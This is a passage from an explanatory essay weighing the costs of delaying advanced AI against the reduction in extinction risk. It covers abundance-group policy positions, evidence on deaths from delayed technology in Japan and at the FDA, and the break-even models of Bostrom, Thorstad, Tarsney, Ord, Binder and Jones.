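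One reply, *"EA/XR" is a rather confusing term*, raises the question of whether society is on an endless track of exponential growth or close to a success that is "fantastical but fundamentally limited". The second possibility would also be a problem for Cowen's argument. If income can rise a thousandfold and no further, people would reach the limit in about 350 years at 2% annual growth and about 700 years at 1%. Faster growth would then be worth less than 350 years of life at the limit, while removing one percentage point of extinction risk would be worth about 10,000 such years if civilisation lasts a million years.

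Cowen could reply that civilisation won't last close to a million years. A commenter on Crawford's post says Cowen believes humanity is almost certain to die out within about a thousand years. If humanity has that little time left, the extra centuries of wealth would be a large part of its future, and efforts to prevent extinction could only postpone it a little. So this disagreement between Cowen and the longtermists is largely about facts, although nobody has a reliable way to settle them.

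Another commenter built a small model in which projects vary in quality, and bad ones can damage the world far more than good ones improve it. Progress did more harm than good when the average project was 0.6 standard deviations better than neutral, but more good than harm at 0.7. Nobody can measure the quality of human projects that finely, so the model illustrates how people with nearly the same beliefs could want opposite things.

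Crawford was "pretty close to agreeing" with one list of the beliefs that longtermists were supposed to hold, and wondered whether the crux was his sympathy for the person-affecting view. Three years later he told Collier that he is neither a utilitarian nor an altruist and wants progress for himself and everyone he cares about. This suggests that, for him at least, the disagreement is partly about values. *The Crux*, a series of posts answering his question, warned against "a great story of a grand philosophical clash" when the two communities had hardly engaged with each other.

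They can also want the same thing for different reasons. Collier mentions a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air. Effective altruists like it as a defence against engineered pandemics, while Crawford likes it because colds and flu keep people from working. In the summer of 2026 Stripe announced a $500 million philanthropic project to eliminate respiratory infections, according to Breakthrough Journal.

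### What abundance groups want done about AI

Crawford told Collier that companies should test models thoroughly before release, monitor them afterwards and plan ahead for more dangerous ones. He also wants stronger defences against pandemics and cyberattacks. He opposes licences for computer chips or model training, and any new agency that must approve AI systems in advance, especially if its officials think their job is to make sure a system is "proven safe". He accepts that society can and should steer which technologies people invent, but complains that those who recommend this in the abstract often end up asking for a general slowdown.

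The Institute for Progress has gone further towards the longtermists. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) responded to the employees' letter on pacing with 23 recommendations. The institute wants Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. It would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI systems, at least $84 million a year. If pacing became necessary, the government would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research, and companies that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and computers to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

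This is a much milder policy than the pause that some longtermists want, and Fist, Khan and colleagues say that AI might still improve much faster under it than it does today. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they write that they "aren't certain" the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, mainly because governments might regulate badly. They therefore accept only measures that would have only minor downsides, or still do some good, if the danger turned out to be small.

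The Abundance Institute has concentrated on limiting state regulation. Its head of AI policy, Neil Chilson, signed Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a January letter in which some forty organisations asked Congress to override certain state AI laws for a limited time. The signatories argue that differing state rules raise costs, hurt start-ups and weaken America against its rivals. They say this would not leave AI unregulated, because existing laws would still apply while Congress wrote a national framework. In *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, Chilson later welcomed the White House's plan for a federal AI law.

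The signatories do not say which laws they would override, and they do not discuss catastrophic risk. If Congress suspended a state's safety rules and then failed to agree on its own, the public would lose some protection. Both institutes could still get what they want if Congress replaced the state laws with the openness rules that the Institute for Progress recommends. The Institute for Progress worries about being unprepared for dangerous AI as well as about clumsy regulation, while Chilson's letter addresses only clumsy regulation.

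The New Republic, which is hostile to the movement, attributes the movement's friendliness to AI partly to its connections. It cites Cheri Bustos, a former congresswoman who lobbied for OpenAI and Oracle before starting the abundance group Next American Era. Breakthrough Journal's contributor admits that the movement is "often aligned with the interests of capital" and hopes for donations from people who get rich when Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX go public. These connections are a reason to read abundance groups' AI proposals carefully. But OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the letter on pacing, so money from AI companies does not necessarily make a group oppose caution.

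Enthusiasts for technology don't always expect it to be safe. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published Fist and Khan on his site, says he loves AI but sees a substantial chance that it will kill most people on Earth within two decades by designing viruses. On the more cautious side, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project wants America and China to temporarily pause the most advanced research, told Semafor in *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* that "we're not exactly de-growthers". He argues that people must avoid AI's risks to enjoy the growth and abundance it could bring. Semafor's writer adds that existing models could support years of economic growth during a pause, given more data centres.

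Many voters don't want new data centres. *Regulate AI now—or else?*, from Faster, Please!, a newsletter for supporters of growth and abundance, reports that only 35% of voters in Virginia, which already has many data centres, would be comfortable with a new one in their community. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to make data centres easier to build and fears that a frightened public will demand a ban on them. A ban would slow dangerous research, but it would also hold back the ordinary uses of AI that both Kokotajlo and the abundance groups want to spread.

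## What is lost when a useful technology arrives late?

If a vaccine arrives a year late, the disease will kill some people that year whom the vaccine would have saved. Deaths caused by a delay are harder to trace than deaths caused by a product, where families can sue and newspapers can print the victims' names. Doctors record the disease as the cause of death, and nobody can tell which of the dead the missing product would have saved.

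Researchers can estimate how many deaths a delay causes by comparing places or periods that had more of a technology with those that had less. The most useful studies concern electricity in Japan and medicines in America, and other researchers dispute the results of both.

### Japan without its reactors

In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. By May 2012 Japan had shut down all its reactors, which had supplied about 30% of its electricity. To avoid blackouts, the government set summer electricity-saving targets for most regions, as high as 15% around Tokyo. It asked households to use fans instead of air conditioning, or at least to set the thermostat to 28°C. The measures were voluntary for households, but 71% of people surveyed in the Tokyo area turned their thermostats up.

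He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, used differences between regional targets to estimate how many people died because of energy-saving campaigns. They compared unusually hot months with ordinary ones in the same prefecture and found that heat killed more people where the target was higher. Each extra day with an average temperature above 30°C led to about 0.09 deaths per 100,000 people without a target, and about 0.25 with the average target of 8.2%. They estimate that the campaigns caused about 7,710 deaths a year, all among people over 65.

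That is about one death in every 140 in Japan. Most of the victims died of heart or lung disease, so a doctor certifying an old man's death from heart failure could not have known whether air conditioning would have saved him.

He and Tanaka checked whether heat had already been growing deadlier before the accident in the regions that later received high targets, and found that it had not. They also reassigned the targets at random 1,000 times, and only about 1% of these random assignments produced an effect as large as the one they had estimated.

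However, Kim, Gasparrini and colleagues had found the opposite in *Heat-Related Mortality in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima Disaster*. They studied daily deaths from May to September between 2008 and 2012, and expected heat to have become more dangerous in the 15 prefectures that cut electricity use by more than 10%. Before the earthquake, a very hot day there raised the risk of death by about 8% compared with a typical day in the same season, but afterwards by only 2%. The danger hardly changed in the other 32 prefectures. In Tokyo, heat was no deadlier when people were saving more electricity.

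Kim and colleagues suggest that the public learned to cope with heat, since the government was also telling people to drink more water, wear hats and shade their windows. Households in the Tokyo region still used air conditioning, but they ran it for a quarter fewer hours a day and set it 1.2°C warmer.

He and Tanaka found the largest effects on older people between 2013 and 2015, after Kim and colleagues' data end. By 2012 nearly every region had an electricity-saving target, so the prefectures Kim and colleagues used for comparison were being asked to save too. These differences could hide a rise in deaths, but they do not easily explain a fall.

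Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi studied only the rise in electricity prices after the accident. They attributed about 1,100 deaths a year to the higher prices, in winter rather than summer. Tanaka and He reply that prices explain only 10 to 30% of the fall in summer electricity use, and that appeals to save power explain most of the rest. Ko (2026), in *Extreme Temperatures and Health Impacts*, found that fewer old people died on very hot days where more homes had solar panels, which fits the idea that access to cheap electricity protects them. But Ko used the mortality data from *Energy Saving May Kill*, so this is not an independent check. Saving electricity probably did kill some people, but the figure of 7,710 is very uncertain.

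Even if the figure is right, it does not show that closing the reactors was a mistake. It leaves out any accident the closures prevented, though it also leaves out deaths from burning more coal and gas. The government could also have kept the reactors shut and told old people to leave their air conditioning on, so some of the deaths may have resulted from a bad public message rather than from caution about nuclear power.

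### Slow medicines and dangerous ones

The US Food and Drug Administration must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it. A 1992 law set the agency targets for deciding faster and let it charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. *Quantifying High Cost Of Caution May Speed Drug Approval Process*, an article from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that wants still faster approval, reports that the median review took nearly three years in 1993 and 15 months in 2007.

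*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) used drug sales to estimate how much patients and companies gained from the change, which made medicines available sooner. The published version, *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2007), puts the gain at $14 billion to $31 billion, or 140,000 to 310,000 life-years, which implies a value of $100,000 per life-year. The life-years were calculated from the money rather than observed in patients, so valuing each one at $200,000 would halve the number.

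Faster approval can also let dangerous drugs through. Philipson and colleagues estimated the harm from drugs that came to market under the new law and were later withdrawn as unsafe. They blamed the law for every withdrawal and assumed that the drugs had helped nobody. This gave what they called an extreme upper bound of about 56,000 life-years lost, much less than the gain from faster approval.

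Faster drug approval may not have produced a net gain. The worst of the withdrawn drugs was Vioxx, a painkiller that caused heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues used the FDA's database of reported side effects and counted 1,349 deaths from Vioxx. Many harms never get reported, because heart attacks are expected in elderly patients. Graham and colleagues instead used records from the health insurer Kaiser to compare patients on Vioxx with patients on similar painkillers. They estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks in the United States. About 44% were fatal, which makes at least 38,000 deaths. If each of those people lost eight years of life, Vioxx alone would cancel almost all of the largest estimated gain from faster approval.

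Nobody knows how many of these deaths a slower review would have prevented. Within a year of approval, a trial had found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking an older painkiller. A longer review might have caught this, but the manufacturer argued at the time that the difference arose because the older drug protected the heart. A slower review might only have delayed the deaths.

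*The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, notes that no drug would win approval on evidence as weak as the evidence about the FDA's own policies. The victims of a dangerous drug can be as hard to identify as the victims of delayed approval, so a critic who asks regulators to count deaths that can't be traced to individuals must count both groups.

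### Counting the cost of a year without better AI

The benefits people expect from AI are far larger. In *Pacing the frontier*, Reece (2026) quotes a September essay in which Anthropic chief Dario Amodei wrote that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". In the same essay, Amodei called for slowing the most capable models, so he evidently thinks the benefits are real and that some delay in getting them is justified.

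The journalist Kelsey Piper, who worried about AI herself, made an early case for taking the losses from delay seriously in a 2023 post called *The Costs of Caution*. She argued that if AI could do the work of medical researchers, slowing it down would also postpone cures. Matthew Barnett, a former AI forecaster who co-founded a company that aims to automate work, has since argued against delay on the grounds that people now alive would die in the meantime. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. The patient may be right to wait for a better surgeon, but his heart could fail while he waits.

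AI has already helped medical research, though it has cured no major disease. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and its makers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. In 2025 the company Insilico Medicine published a trial of a drug for a fatal lung disease. AI had helped choose the drug's biological target and its molecule. Over twelve weeks, patients on the highest dose gained lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost some. But the trial had only 71 patients and was meant mainly to test whether the drug was safe.

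Any estimate of what would be lost by delaying AI is a forecast. Accelerationists who dismiss estimates of extinction risk as guesswork should be just as wary of their own estimates of lives saved. But a rough calculation can still show how large the benefits would have to be to justify a given risk.

At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year. Suppose AI would one day prevent 30% of those deaths. If it arrives a year late, about 19 million people die who would otherwise have been saved. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so this equals the expected deaths from a 0.23% chance of killing everyone:

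break-even risk = (share of deaths prevented × deaths per year) / world population

= (0.30 × 62 million) / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.23%

If a year's delay lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.23 percentage points, it would save more of the people now alive than it cost. If it lowered the chance by less, it would cost more than it saved. The break-even point moves with the share of deaths that AI would prevent:

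| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Deaths from a year's delay | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 million | 0.04 percentage points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.08 percentage points |
| 30% | 19 million | 0.23 percentage points |
| 60% | 37 million | 0.45 percentage points |
| 100% | 62 million | 0.76 percentage points |

The 19 million deaths would be spread over many years. Suppose AI's benefits grow evenly over twenty years, preventing 1.5% of deaths in the first year, 3% in the second and so on up to 30%. With a year's delay, each increase comes a year later, so a little under a million more people die in each of the twenty years. The total is still 19 million, but the loss would be hard to notice in any single year.

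McAleese guessed that a year of safety research would cut the risk from AI by about one percentage point. If he is right, a year's delay would save lives on balance even if AI would have prevented every death on Earth that year. If the true figure is a tenth of a point, the delay would still save lives on balance if AI would have prevented 10% of deaths, but not 30%. For people who care only about those now alive, the dispute is therefore largely a factual one about how much good AI would do and how much safer a year's delay would make it.

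Counting deaths gives equal weight to the death of a ninety-year-old and the death of a child. Most people who die in a given year are old, whereas extinction would also kill the young. Suppose each person saved by AI would live another ten years, while the average person alive today has about forty years left. Then a year's delay breaks even if it reduces the risk of extinction by about 0.06 percentage points, instead of 0.23, so counting years of life makes delay easier to justify.

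But if AI stopped people from ageing, as Bostrom's life-expectancy models assume, an old person it saved could have as many years left as a child. The break-even point would then return to at least 0.23 points. It would probably rise further, because a cure for ageing would prevent far more than 30% of deaths.

The sum also omits illness and poverty that do not kill, which would strengthen the case against delay, and disasters that might kill millions without ending humanity, which would weaken it. The largest omission is future people. If extinction would also prevent the hundred trillion future lives in the smallest population that Greaves and MacAskill tabulate, a chance of extinction of only about one in five million would match the 19 million deaths in expected lives lost.

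### Would slower models mean slower cures?

The calculation assumes that delaying AI by a year delays its benefits by a year. But a new drug also has to pass clinical trials, be manufactured and reach patients. If these steps take most of the time, delaying the model may seem to matter little.

Delaying an AI model by a year can delay a drug it discovers by a full year, even when clinical trials account for nearly all of the wait. If a model finds a drug in 2030 and the trials take eight years, patients get it in 2038. If the model comes a year later, they get it in 2039. The delay to patients is shorter only if the drug would have had to wait anyway because hospitals or factories were already busy with other drugs.

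Better AI models may well produce promising molecules much faster than doctors can recruit patients to test them, and extra molecules would then only lengthen the queue for trials. An accelerationist could reply that better models would also choose better molecules. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so a model that could spot the failures in advance would free many trial places. In that case, slower AI progress would still mean fewer cures.

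Even a proven cure may take decades to reach everyone who needs it. Doctors have long had drugs that cure most cases of tuberculosis, yet the disease still kills more than a million people a year, mostly in poor countries. Preventing these deaths depends more on clinics and money than on better AI models, which is a reason to doubt that AI would quickly prevent 30% of deaths, let alone all.

People can also get more from the AI they already have. In a 2026 podcast episode for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that favours a slowdown, Luisa Rodriguez argues that today's models alone "could still transform science, medicine, and the economy". She does not estimate how much they would achieve. If today's models could deliver twenty of the thirty percentage points in the example, slowing only the frontier for a year would lead to about 6 million deaths instead of 19 million, and the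 break-even point would fall to 0.08 percentage points.

That division is as much a guess as the 30% itself, and it may overestimate what existing models can do. Diseases that researchers have failed to cure for decades, such as Alzheimer's, may need a more capable system. People with those diseases would then suffer most of the harm from a slowdown, even if everyone else lost very little.

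## How long a delay is a lower risk of extinction worth?

The break-even figure of 0.23 percentage points for a year's delay is based only on people now alive. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which begins with the case for speed, makes the best-known argument that far longer delays are worthwhile if future people count equally.

### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom observes that stars are shining on empty space, and that energy which could support people is going to waste. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, to contain about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at once. Suppose each lives for a century, which is about three billion seconds:

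10^23 lives / (3.2 × 10^9 seconds) ≈ 3 × 10^13 lives per second

Bostrom estimates that every second of delay in settling our local supercluster loses over ten trillion potential lives. If minds could run on computers powered by the stars, he puts the loss at about 10^29 lives a second. The exact numbers matter less to him than the fact that they are huge.

The lives "lost" in this calculation are those of people who never exist, so the loss counts only on an impersonal view. On that view, the case for speed looks overwhelming. An inventor who brought space settlement forward by one second would do as much good as saving ten trillion lives with bed nets, which at $4,000 per life would cost several hundred times the world's yearly income.

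### Why one percentage point outweighs ten million years

Bostrom points out that a delay loses only the time it takes, whereas extinction would end everything that could have come afterwards. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, treats the value of humanity's future as the area under a curve that plots how well things are going at each moment. If the end date is fixed, a delay removes a narrow strip of that area, while extinction removes nearly all of it.

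Bostrom does not print the calculation behind his figure of over ten million years for one percentage point, but it is short. Suppose that a settled civilisation would last a billion years and be equally good in each of them, and that humanity has a chance p of getting there. A policy delays settlement by d years and raises the chance by Δ. It breaks even when

(p + Δ) × (1 billion − d) = p × 1 billion

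d = 1 billion × Δ / (p + Δ)

If a policy raises humanity's chance of survival from 99% to 100%, it is worth a delay of up to 10 million years. If it raises the chance from 50% to 51%, it is worth a delay of nearly 20 million years, because a delay makes no difference if humanity dies out anyway. These figures assume a future of 1 billion years, but galaxies last for billions, so the true figures could be several times larger.

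By the same calculation, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about one part in a billion. That is more than two million times smaller than the 0.23 percentage points needed to make it worthwhile for people now alive. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk.

### What the sum takes for granted

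Bostrom assumes that the value of lives adds up, so that a trillion happy people are a thousand times as good as a billion. Someone who values variety might think that the millionth settled planet adds little. Bostrom replies that his conclusion holds as long as a significant part of what matters keeps adding up. It does not hold for someone who cares only about people now alive, and Bostrom already thought in 2003 that such a person should give more weight to speed.

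Bostrom also assumes that a good life matters equally whenever somebody lives it. He says his conclusion would still hold with some discounting of the future, but a constant yearly rate would have to be extremely low. At 1% a year, raising the chance of success from 50% to 51% justifies a delay of only about two years. Justifying a delay of ten million years would require a rate of around one part in a billion. An ordinary economist can therefore easily reject Bostrom's figure, but Cowen cannot, because he refuses to discount welfare at all.

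The delay must also end, since a permanent halt would itself be an existential disaster by Bostrom's definition. Suppose a pause would raise humanity's chance of success from 90% to 91% if it eventually ended. It would do more harm than good if it had more than about a 1.1% chance of never ending. Accelerationists who accept Bostrom's values would therefore make a stronger case by arguing that pauses become permanent than by pointing to the stars wasted during a delay.

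Finally, the delay must lower the total risk. A pause in which nobody does safety work achieves little, and humanity faces other dangers while it waits. Even if natural disasters were the only other threat, at McAleese's figure of one in a million per year, humanity's chance of surviving a ten-million-year wait would be about one in 22,000, so it would be a mistake to read Bostrom's figure as advice to wait that long.

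The main drawback of waiting is therefore the other dangers, and the lost starlight hardly matters. If those dangers carry a risk of one in a million per year, raising the chance of success from 50% to 51% would justify a wait of about 20,000 years. If nuclear war, pandemics and the rest add up to 0.1% a year, it would justify about 20 years.

### If the danger never passes

Bostrom's calculation assumes that a civilisation that survives the present dangers will last a billion more years. The philosopher David Thorstad objected in 2022 that people who believe existential risk is high now need a reason to think it will be low later. If it stays high, humanity could survive this century and still die out in the next.

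If the risk in every century is r, and humanity gets through the present one, it can expect to last about 1/r centuries in all. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point adds 1% of that:

| Risk in every century | Expected length of the future after surviving this century | Gain from one percentage point less risk now |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 years | 5 years |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 100 years |
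| 0.01% | 1 million years | 10,000 years |
| 0.00001% | 1 billion years | 10 million years |

Someone who thinks humanity runs a 20% risk of extinction every century should expect civilisation to last about 500 more years, and so should value a one-percentage-point cut in this century's risk at about five extra years of civilisation. That is still a great deal, about 40 billion years of life at today's population. But, perhaps surprisingly, a higher estimate of the risk per century makes preventing extinction less valuable.

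Most longtermists reply that the danger is temporary and later centuries will be much safer. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, calls this plausible but highly speculative. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids but would offer much less protection from hostile AI or engineered germs. He also notes that people a hundred years ago could not have imagined most of the existential risks that worry us today, so our descendants may discover new ones.

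A better reply does not require confidence that the danger will pass. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% a century forever, and a 1% chance that it falls to 0.00001%. Reducing the risk now by one percentage point is then worth about 100,000 years on average, and nearly all of that comes from the unlikely case. A critic who rejects this conclusion has to be almost certain that civilisation will never become safe, or refuse to let unlikely outcomes dominate the average.

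### Can anyone make a difference that lasts?

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other option is to spend the money on preventing extinction, and he asks how long any difference it makes would last.

Tarsney assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for the next thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving them by at least one percentage point. A million-dollar donation buys about 20,000 hours of work, two trillionths of all the work people will do in that time, and therefore raises the chance of survival by about 2 × 10^-14. He considers this estimate much too pessimistic, and chose it to make the longtermist case harder to establish.

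Later events could erase the difference. Humanity might survive one catastrophe and die in another, or a new intelligent species might have evolved to replace us if we had died out. If people never leave the solar system, and life on Earth is worth six billion healthy years each year, the donation is worth

2 × 10^-14 × 6 billion = 0.00012 healthy years

for each year that the difference lasts. It would take about 83 million years to match the health programmes. Tarsney concludes that the donation is the better choice only if such events come less often than about 0.000000012 times a year, which he thinks very demanding for a species on one planet. If people settle the galaxy, much more depends on their survival, and events of this kind could come as often as 0.000135 times a year, or about once in 7,400 years.

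These limits depend heavily on the pessimistic assumptions. If the donation cut the risk by one in ten billion, and the solar system eventually held a hundred times as much value as it does now, the limit without space settlement would rise to about 0.6% a year.

Tarsney then allows for his own uncertainty. He gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to large-scale space settlement and, if that happens, a one-in-a-thousand chance that erasing events come no more than once in a million years. This makes the donation worth at least 47 times as much as the health programmes. But nearly all of its value now depends on a one-in-a-million possibility, as well as the tiny chance that the money makes any difference. The combined probability could be 10^-18 or less. Tarsney is uneasy about letting such probabilities decide what to do, although he thinks the case for longtermism survives if one is willing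 to rely on them.

This worry applies much less to a government that could slow AI. If its policy lowered the risk by one percentage point, it would change the odds 500 billion times as much as Tarsney's donation. Even if erasing events came once every thousand years, that reduction would be worth about ten years of civilisation. The government needs good evidence that the slowdown would reduce the risk by that much, but it does not need to care about tiny probabilities or distant galaxies.

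### Does faster progress bring the end closer?

Thorstad and Tarsney give reasons to think that preventing extinction is worth less than Bostrom supposed. Delay may also do less harm than he supposed. Ord shows in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that the harm depends on how humanity will end.

Suppose a civilisation lasts for ten decades and its quality of life rises steadily from 1 in the first decade to 10 in the last, for a total of 55. A burst of progress then makes every stage arrive a decade earlier. If an asteroid is going to end the civilisation on a fixed date, its people skip the decade at level 1 and gain one at level 11, so the total rises to 65.

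But suppose the last stage of progress is an invention that kills everyone. Faster progress brings that invention forward too. The people go straight to level 2, reach level 10 a decade early and then die, so the total is 54. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, where you reach the best songs sooner but hear one fewer good song.

The same reasoning applies in reverse to delay. If humanity will destroy itself when it reaches a certain stage of technology, delaying progress by a year adds another year of life at today's standard and loses nothing. If the sun or an asteroid will end humanity on a fixed date, the delay loses a year at the end, which might be much better than this one.

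Ord doesn't claim to know which kind of ending is more likely. He criticises the usual economic case for speeding up progress, but insists that he isn't arguing that progress is bad. Economists often assume that progress continues forever, so there is always a better year to bring forward. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme, which pays each investor with the next one's money, so the debt never seems to come due.

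He suggests a way to rescue the case for progress. If the final years would be ten times as good as the present ones, speeding up progress gives up one good year now for a chance q of gaining ten:

expected gain = 10q − 1

Speeding up progress has positive expected value if there is more than a 10% chance that the end date is fixed. With Bostrom's settled supercluster, the final years would hold more than ten trillion times as many people as there are today, so a chance of one in ten trillion would be enough. Ord's objection is therefore much stronger against an economist who expects people to become several times richer than against someone who expects them to settle the stars. But a future that large also makes survival far more important, so this defence of progress does not make it safe to ignore the risks.

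*Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, a request for replies on the Progress Forum, received one answer, which recommends Aschenbrenner's argument that growth can shorten the dangerous period. Ord would welcome a good argument of this kind, but considers it a different case for progress, based on making the future longer instead of better. He doubts that protection from natural disasters can provide such an argument, since the fossil record suggests that their chance of causing human extinction is less than 1 in 1,000 per century.

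### When to stop waiting

Researchers tend to fix the easiest safety problems first, so the tenth year of a pause may achieve much less than the first. Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a simple model of how long to wait when the benefits of waiting shrink in this way. In the model, building superintelligence carries a one-off risk that falls as safety research improves, while other dangers threaten extinction every year. The best length of delay is the one that maximises humanity's chance of surviving both.

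Suppose that a superintelligence built today has an 80% chance of being safe, and that another year's work would raise this to 81%, a relative increase of 1.25%. Waiting is worthwhile if the risk of extinction from other causes that year is below 1.25%. In general, people should wait as long as the yearly relative increase in the chance of success is greater than the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, and build when the two are equal.

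If the one-off risk falls at a steady rate k, and the other dangers come to h per year, people should build when the remaining risk has dropped to

h / (h + k)

Suppose building a technology carries a one-off extinction risk that starts at 20% and falls by about a tenth each year. If other extinction risks total 0.1% a year, the best time to build is after about 30 years, when the one-off risk is 1%. If they total 1% a year, the best time is after about 8 years, when the one-off risk is 9%. If natural disasters are the only other danger, the best time is after about a century.

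These delays are much shorter than Bostrom's ten million years, although the model favours caution by ignoring everything that happens to people while they wait, including their deaths from cancer and old age. The danger of dying out from something else and the shrinking benefit of more research limit the wait. A country that fears its own destruction might reason in the same way about its own survival instead of humanity's. If it put that danger at 1% a year, it would build at a 9% risk, even if it would be best for humanity to wait until the risk was 1%.

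If waiting brings no improvement, the rule is to build superintelligence immediately, however high the risk. This is correct within the model, which assumes that humanity will eventually die out without superintelligence, but it is a poor guide for anyone who would be content with a few thousand more years of ordinary human life.

### How much danger is wealth worth?

Binder's model leaves out the higher living standards that AI could bring. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, models a planner who can run an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a yearly risk of killing everyone. The planner chooses how many years to run it. Once the planner stops, the risk disappears and people keep the living standard they have reached.

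American policymakers value a year of life at about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. If running the AI for another year carries a 1% risk of extinction, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so the planner should keep it running. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and the planner should switch it off immediately.

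As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters relatively more. At a 1% risk, the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon this happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called gamma (γ). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3 it adds a quarter as much. Jones obtains these results for a 1% yearly risk:

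| γ | Years to run the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

When γ is 1, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity in return for a 55-fold rise in living standards. For comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. At a 2% yearly risk, the planner never runs the AI, whichever of the three values γ takes. Jones says he made up both risk figures. We can conclude little from the model without knowing the real risk, because switching between his two figures changes how long the planner runs the AI from forty years to none.

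When γ is 2 or more, consumption can also improve life only up to a limit. In Jones's version with γ at 2, even infinite wealth would make a year of life only about 17% better for the average American. Getting that wealth immediately would be worth at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. This is a serious problem for techno-optimists who rely mainly on rising incomes, because people in rich countries already have most of the benefit that consumption can provide.

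Poorer people have more to gain. In the version where γ is 1, a year of life is worth about 3.7 times a year's consumption to people who consume a tenth as much as the average American. If another year of AI carries a 2% risk of extinction, that risk is as bad for them as losing 7.4% of a year's consumption, and they would want to continue, while the average American would want to stop. Both would face the same risk of extinction, so neither could choose for themselves alone.

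Longer lives change the results more than wealth does. Jones notes that they are "in the same units" as extinction, because both affect how long people live, and that the value of extra years need not fall as quickly as the value of extra dollars. Suppose AI would double a person's remaining life from 40 years to 80. If she cared only about her expected years of life, she would accept up to a 50% risk of immediate death, compared with one in seven for infinite wealth. Jones finds that medical gains from AI can make large existential risks acceptable even to a planner who cares a great deal about the future.

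Bostrom compares getting the benefits now with getting them later, while Jones's planner gives up any growth he does not take. If a country could pause, make AI safer and then collect most of the same benefits, the case for accepting a one-in-three risk would be much weaker. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to allow pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code for the published table of optimal pauses, and said that a pause was worthwhile in some cases once the code was corrected.

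Governments can also pay to reduce the danger without stopping AI development. Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that the United States gave up about 4% of its national income during the Covid pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's income. Spread over twenty years, that would be $5,000 a year.

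This calculation counts only people already alive, so accepting it doesn't require longtermism. But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole 1% risk, and a government should spend that much only if doing so would remove all of it. Extra spending may also stop helping at some point, because the number of capable safety researchers is limited and some experiments take time however well they are funded. In that case, there would still be a reason to slow down.

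## What if only people now alive count?

Jones's calculation about spending on AI safety counts only people already alive. Bostrom's 2026 paper does the same for the harder question of when to launch superintelligence. He leaves the interests of future people to later work, which he admits in a note above the paper "might never get done". He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens, digital minds with moral claims and the possibility that we live in a simulation. When readers objected, he replied that he would not endorse this view all things considered, but that it helps to work out one part of a complicated ethics at a time.

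Bostrom thinks people who fear AI often wrongly compare developing superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Someone who refuses to play can expect to go home unharmed, but people who forgo superintelligence will still die, probably within a few decades. He therefore prefers his comparison with the heart patient.

### How a 97% risk could lengthen the average life

People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy person in her early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who kept that rate for ever would live about 1,400 more years on average. If a launch would kill everyone with probability x and otherwise succeed, it raises life expectancy when

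(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The result depends on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence only extended the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the highest risk worth taking would be 33%. It would rise to 67% if those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, and to 93% if they were ten times as good.

This calculation shows much less than it seems to. It considers only life expectancy. A pill with a 96% chance of killing you immediately and a 4% chance of giving you 1,400 years would raise your life expectancy from 40 years to 56, but hardly anyone would take it. The calculation also compares launching today with never launching, when people could launch later, after making the system safer. Bostrom told a critic that it isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and his other models drop both simplifications.

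### How long should the living wait?

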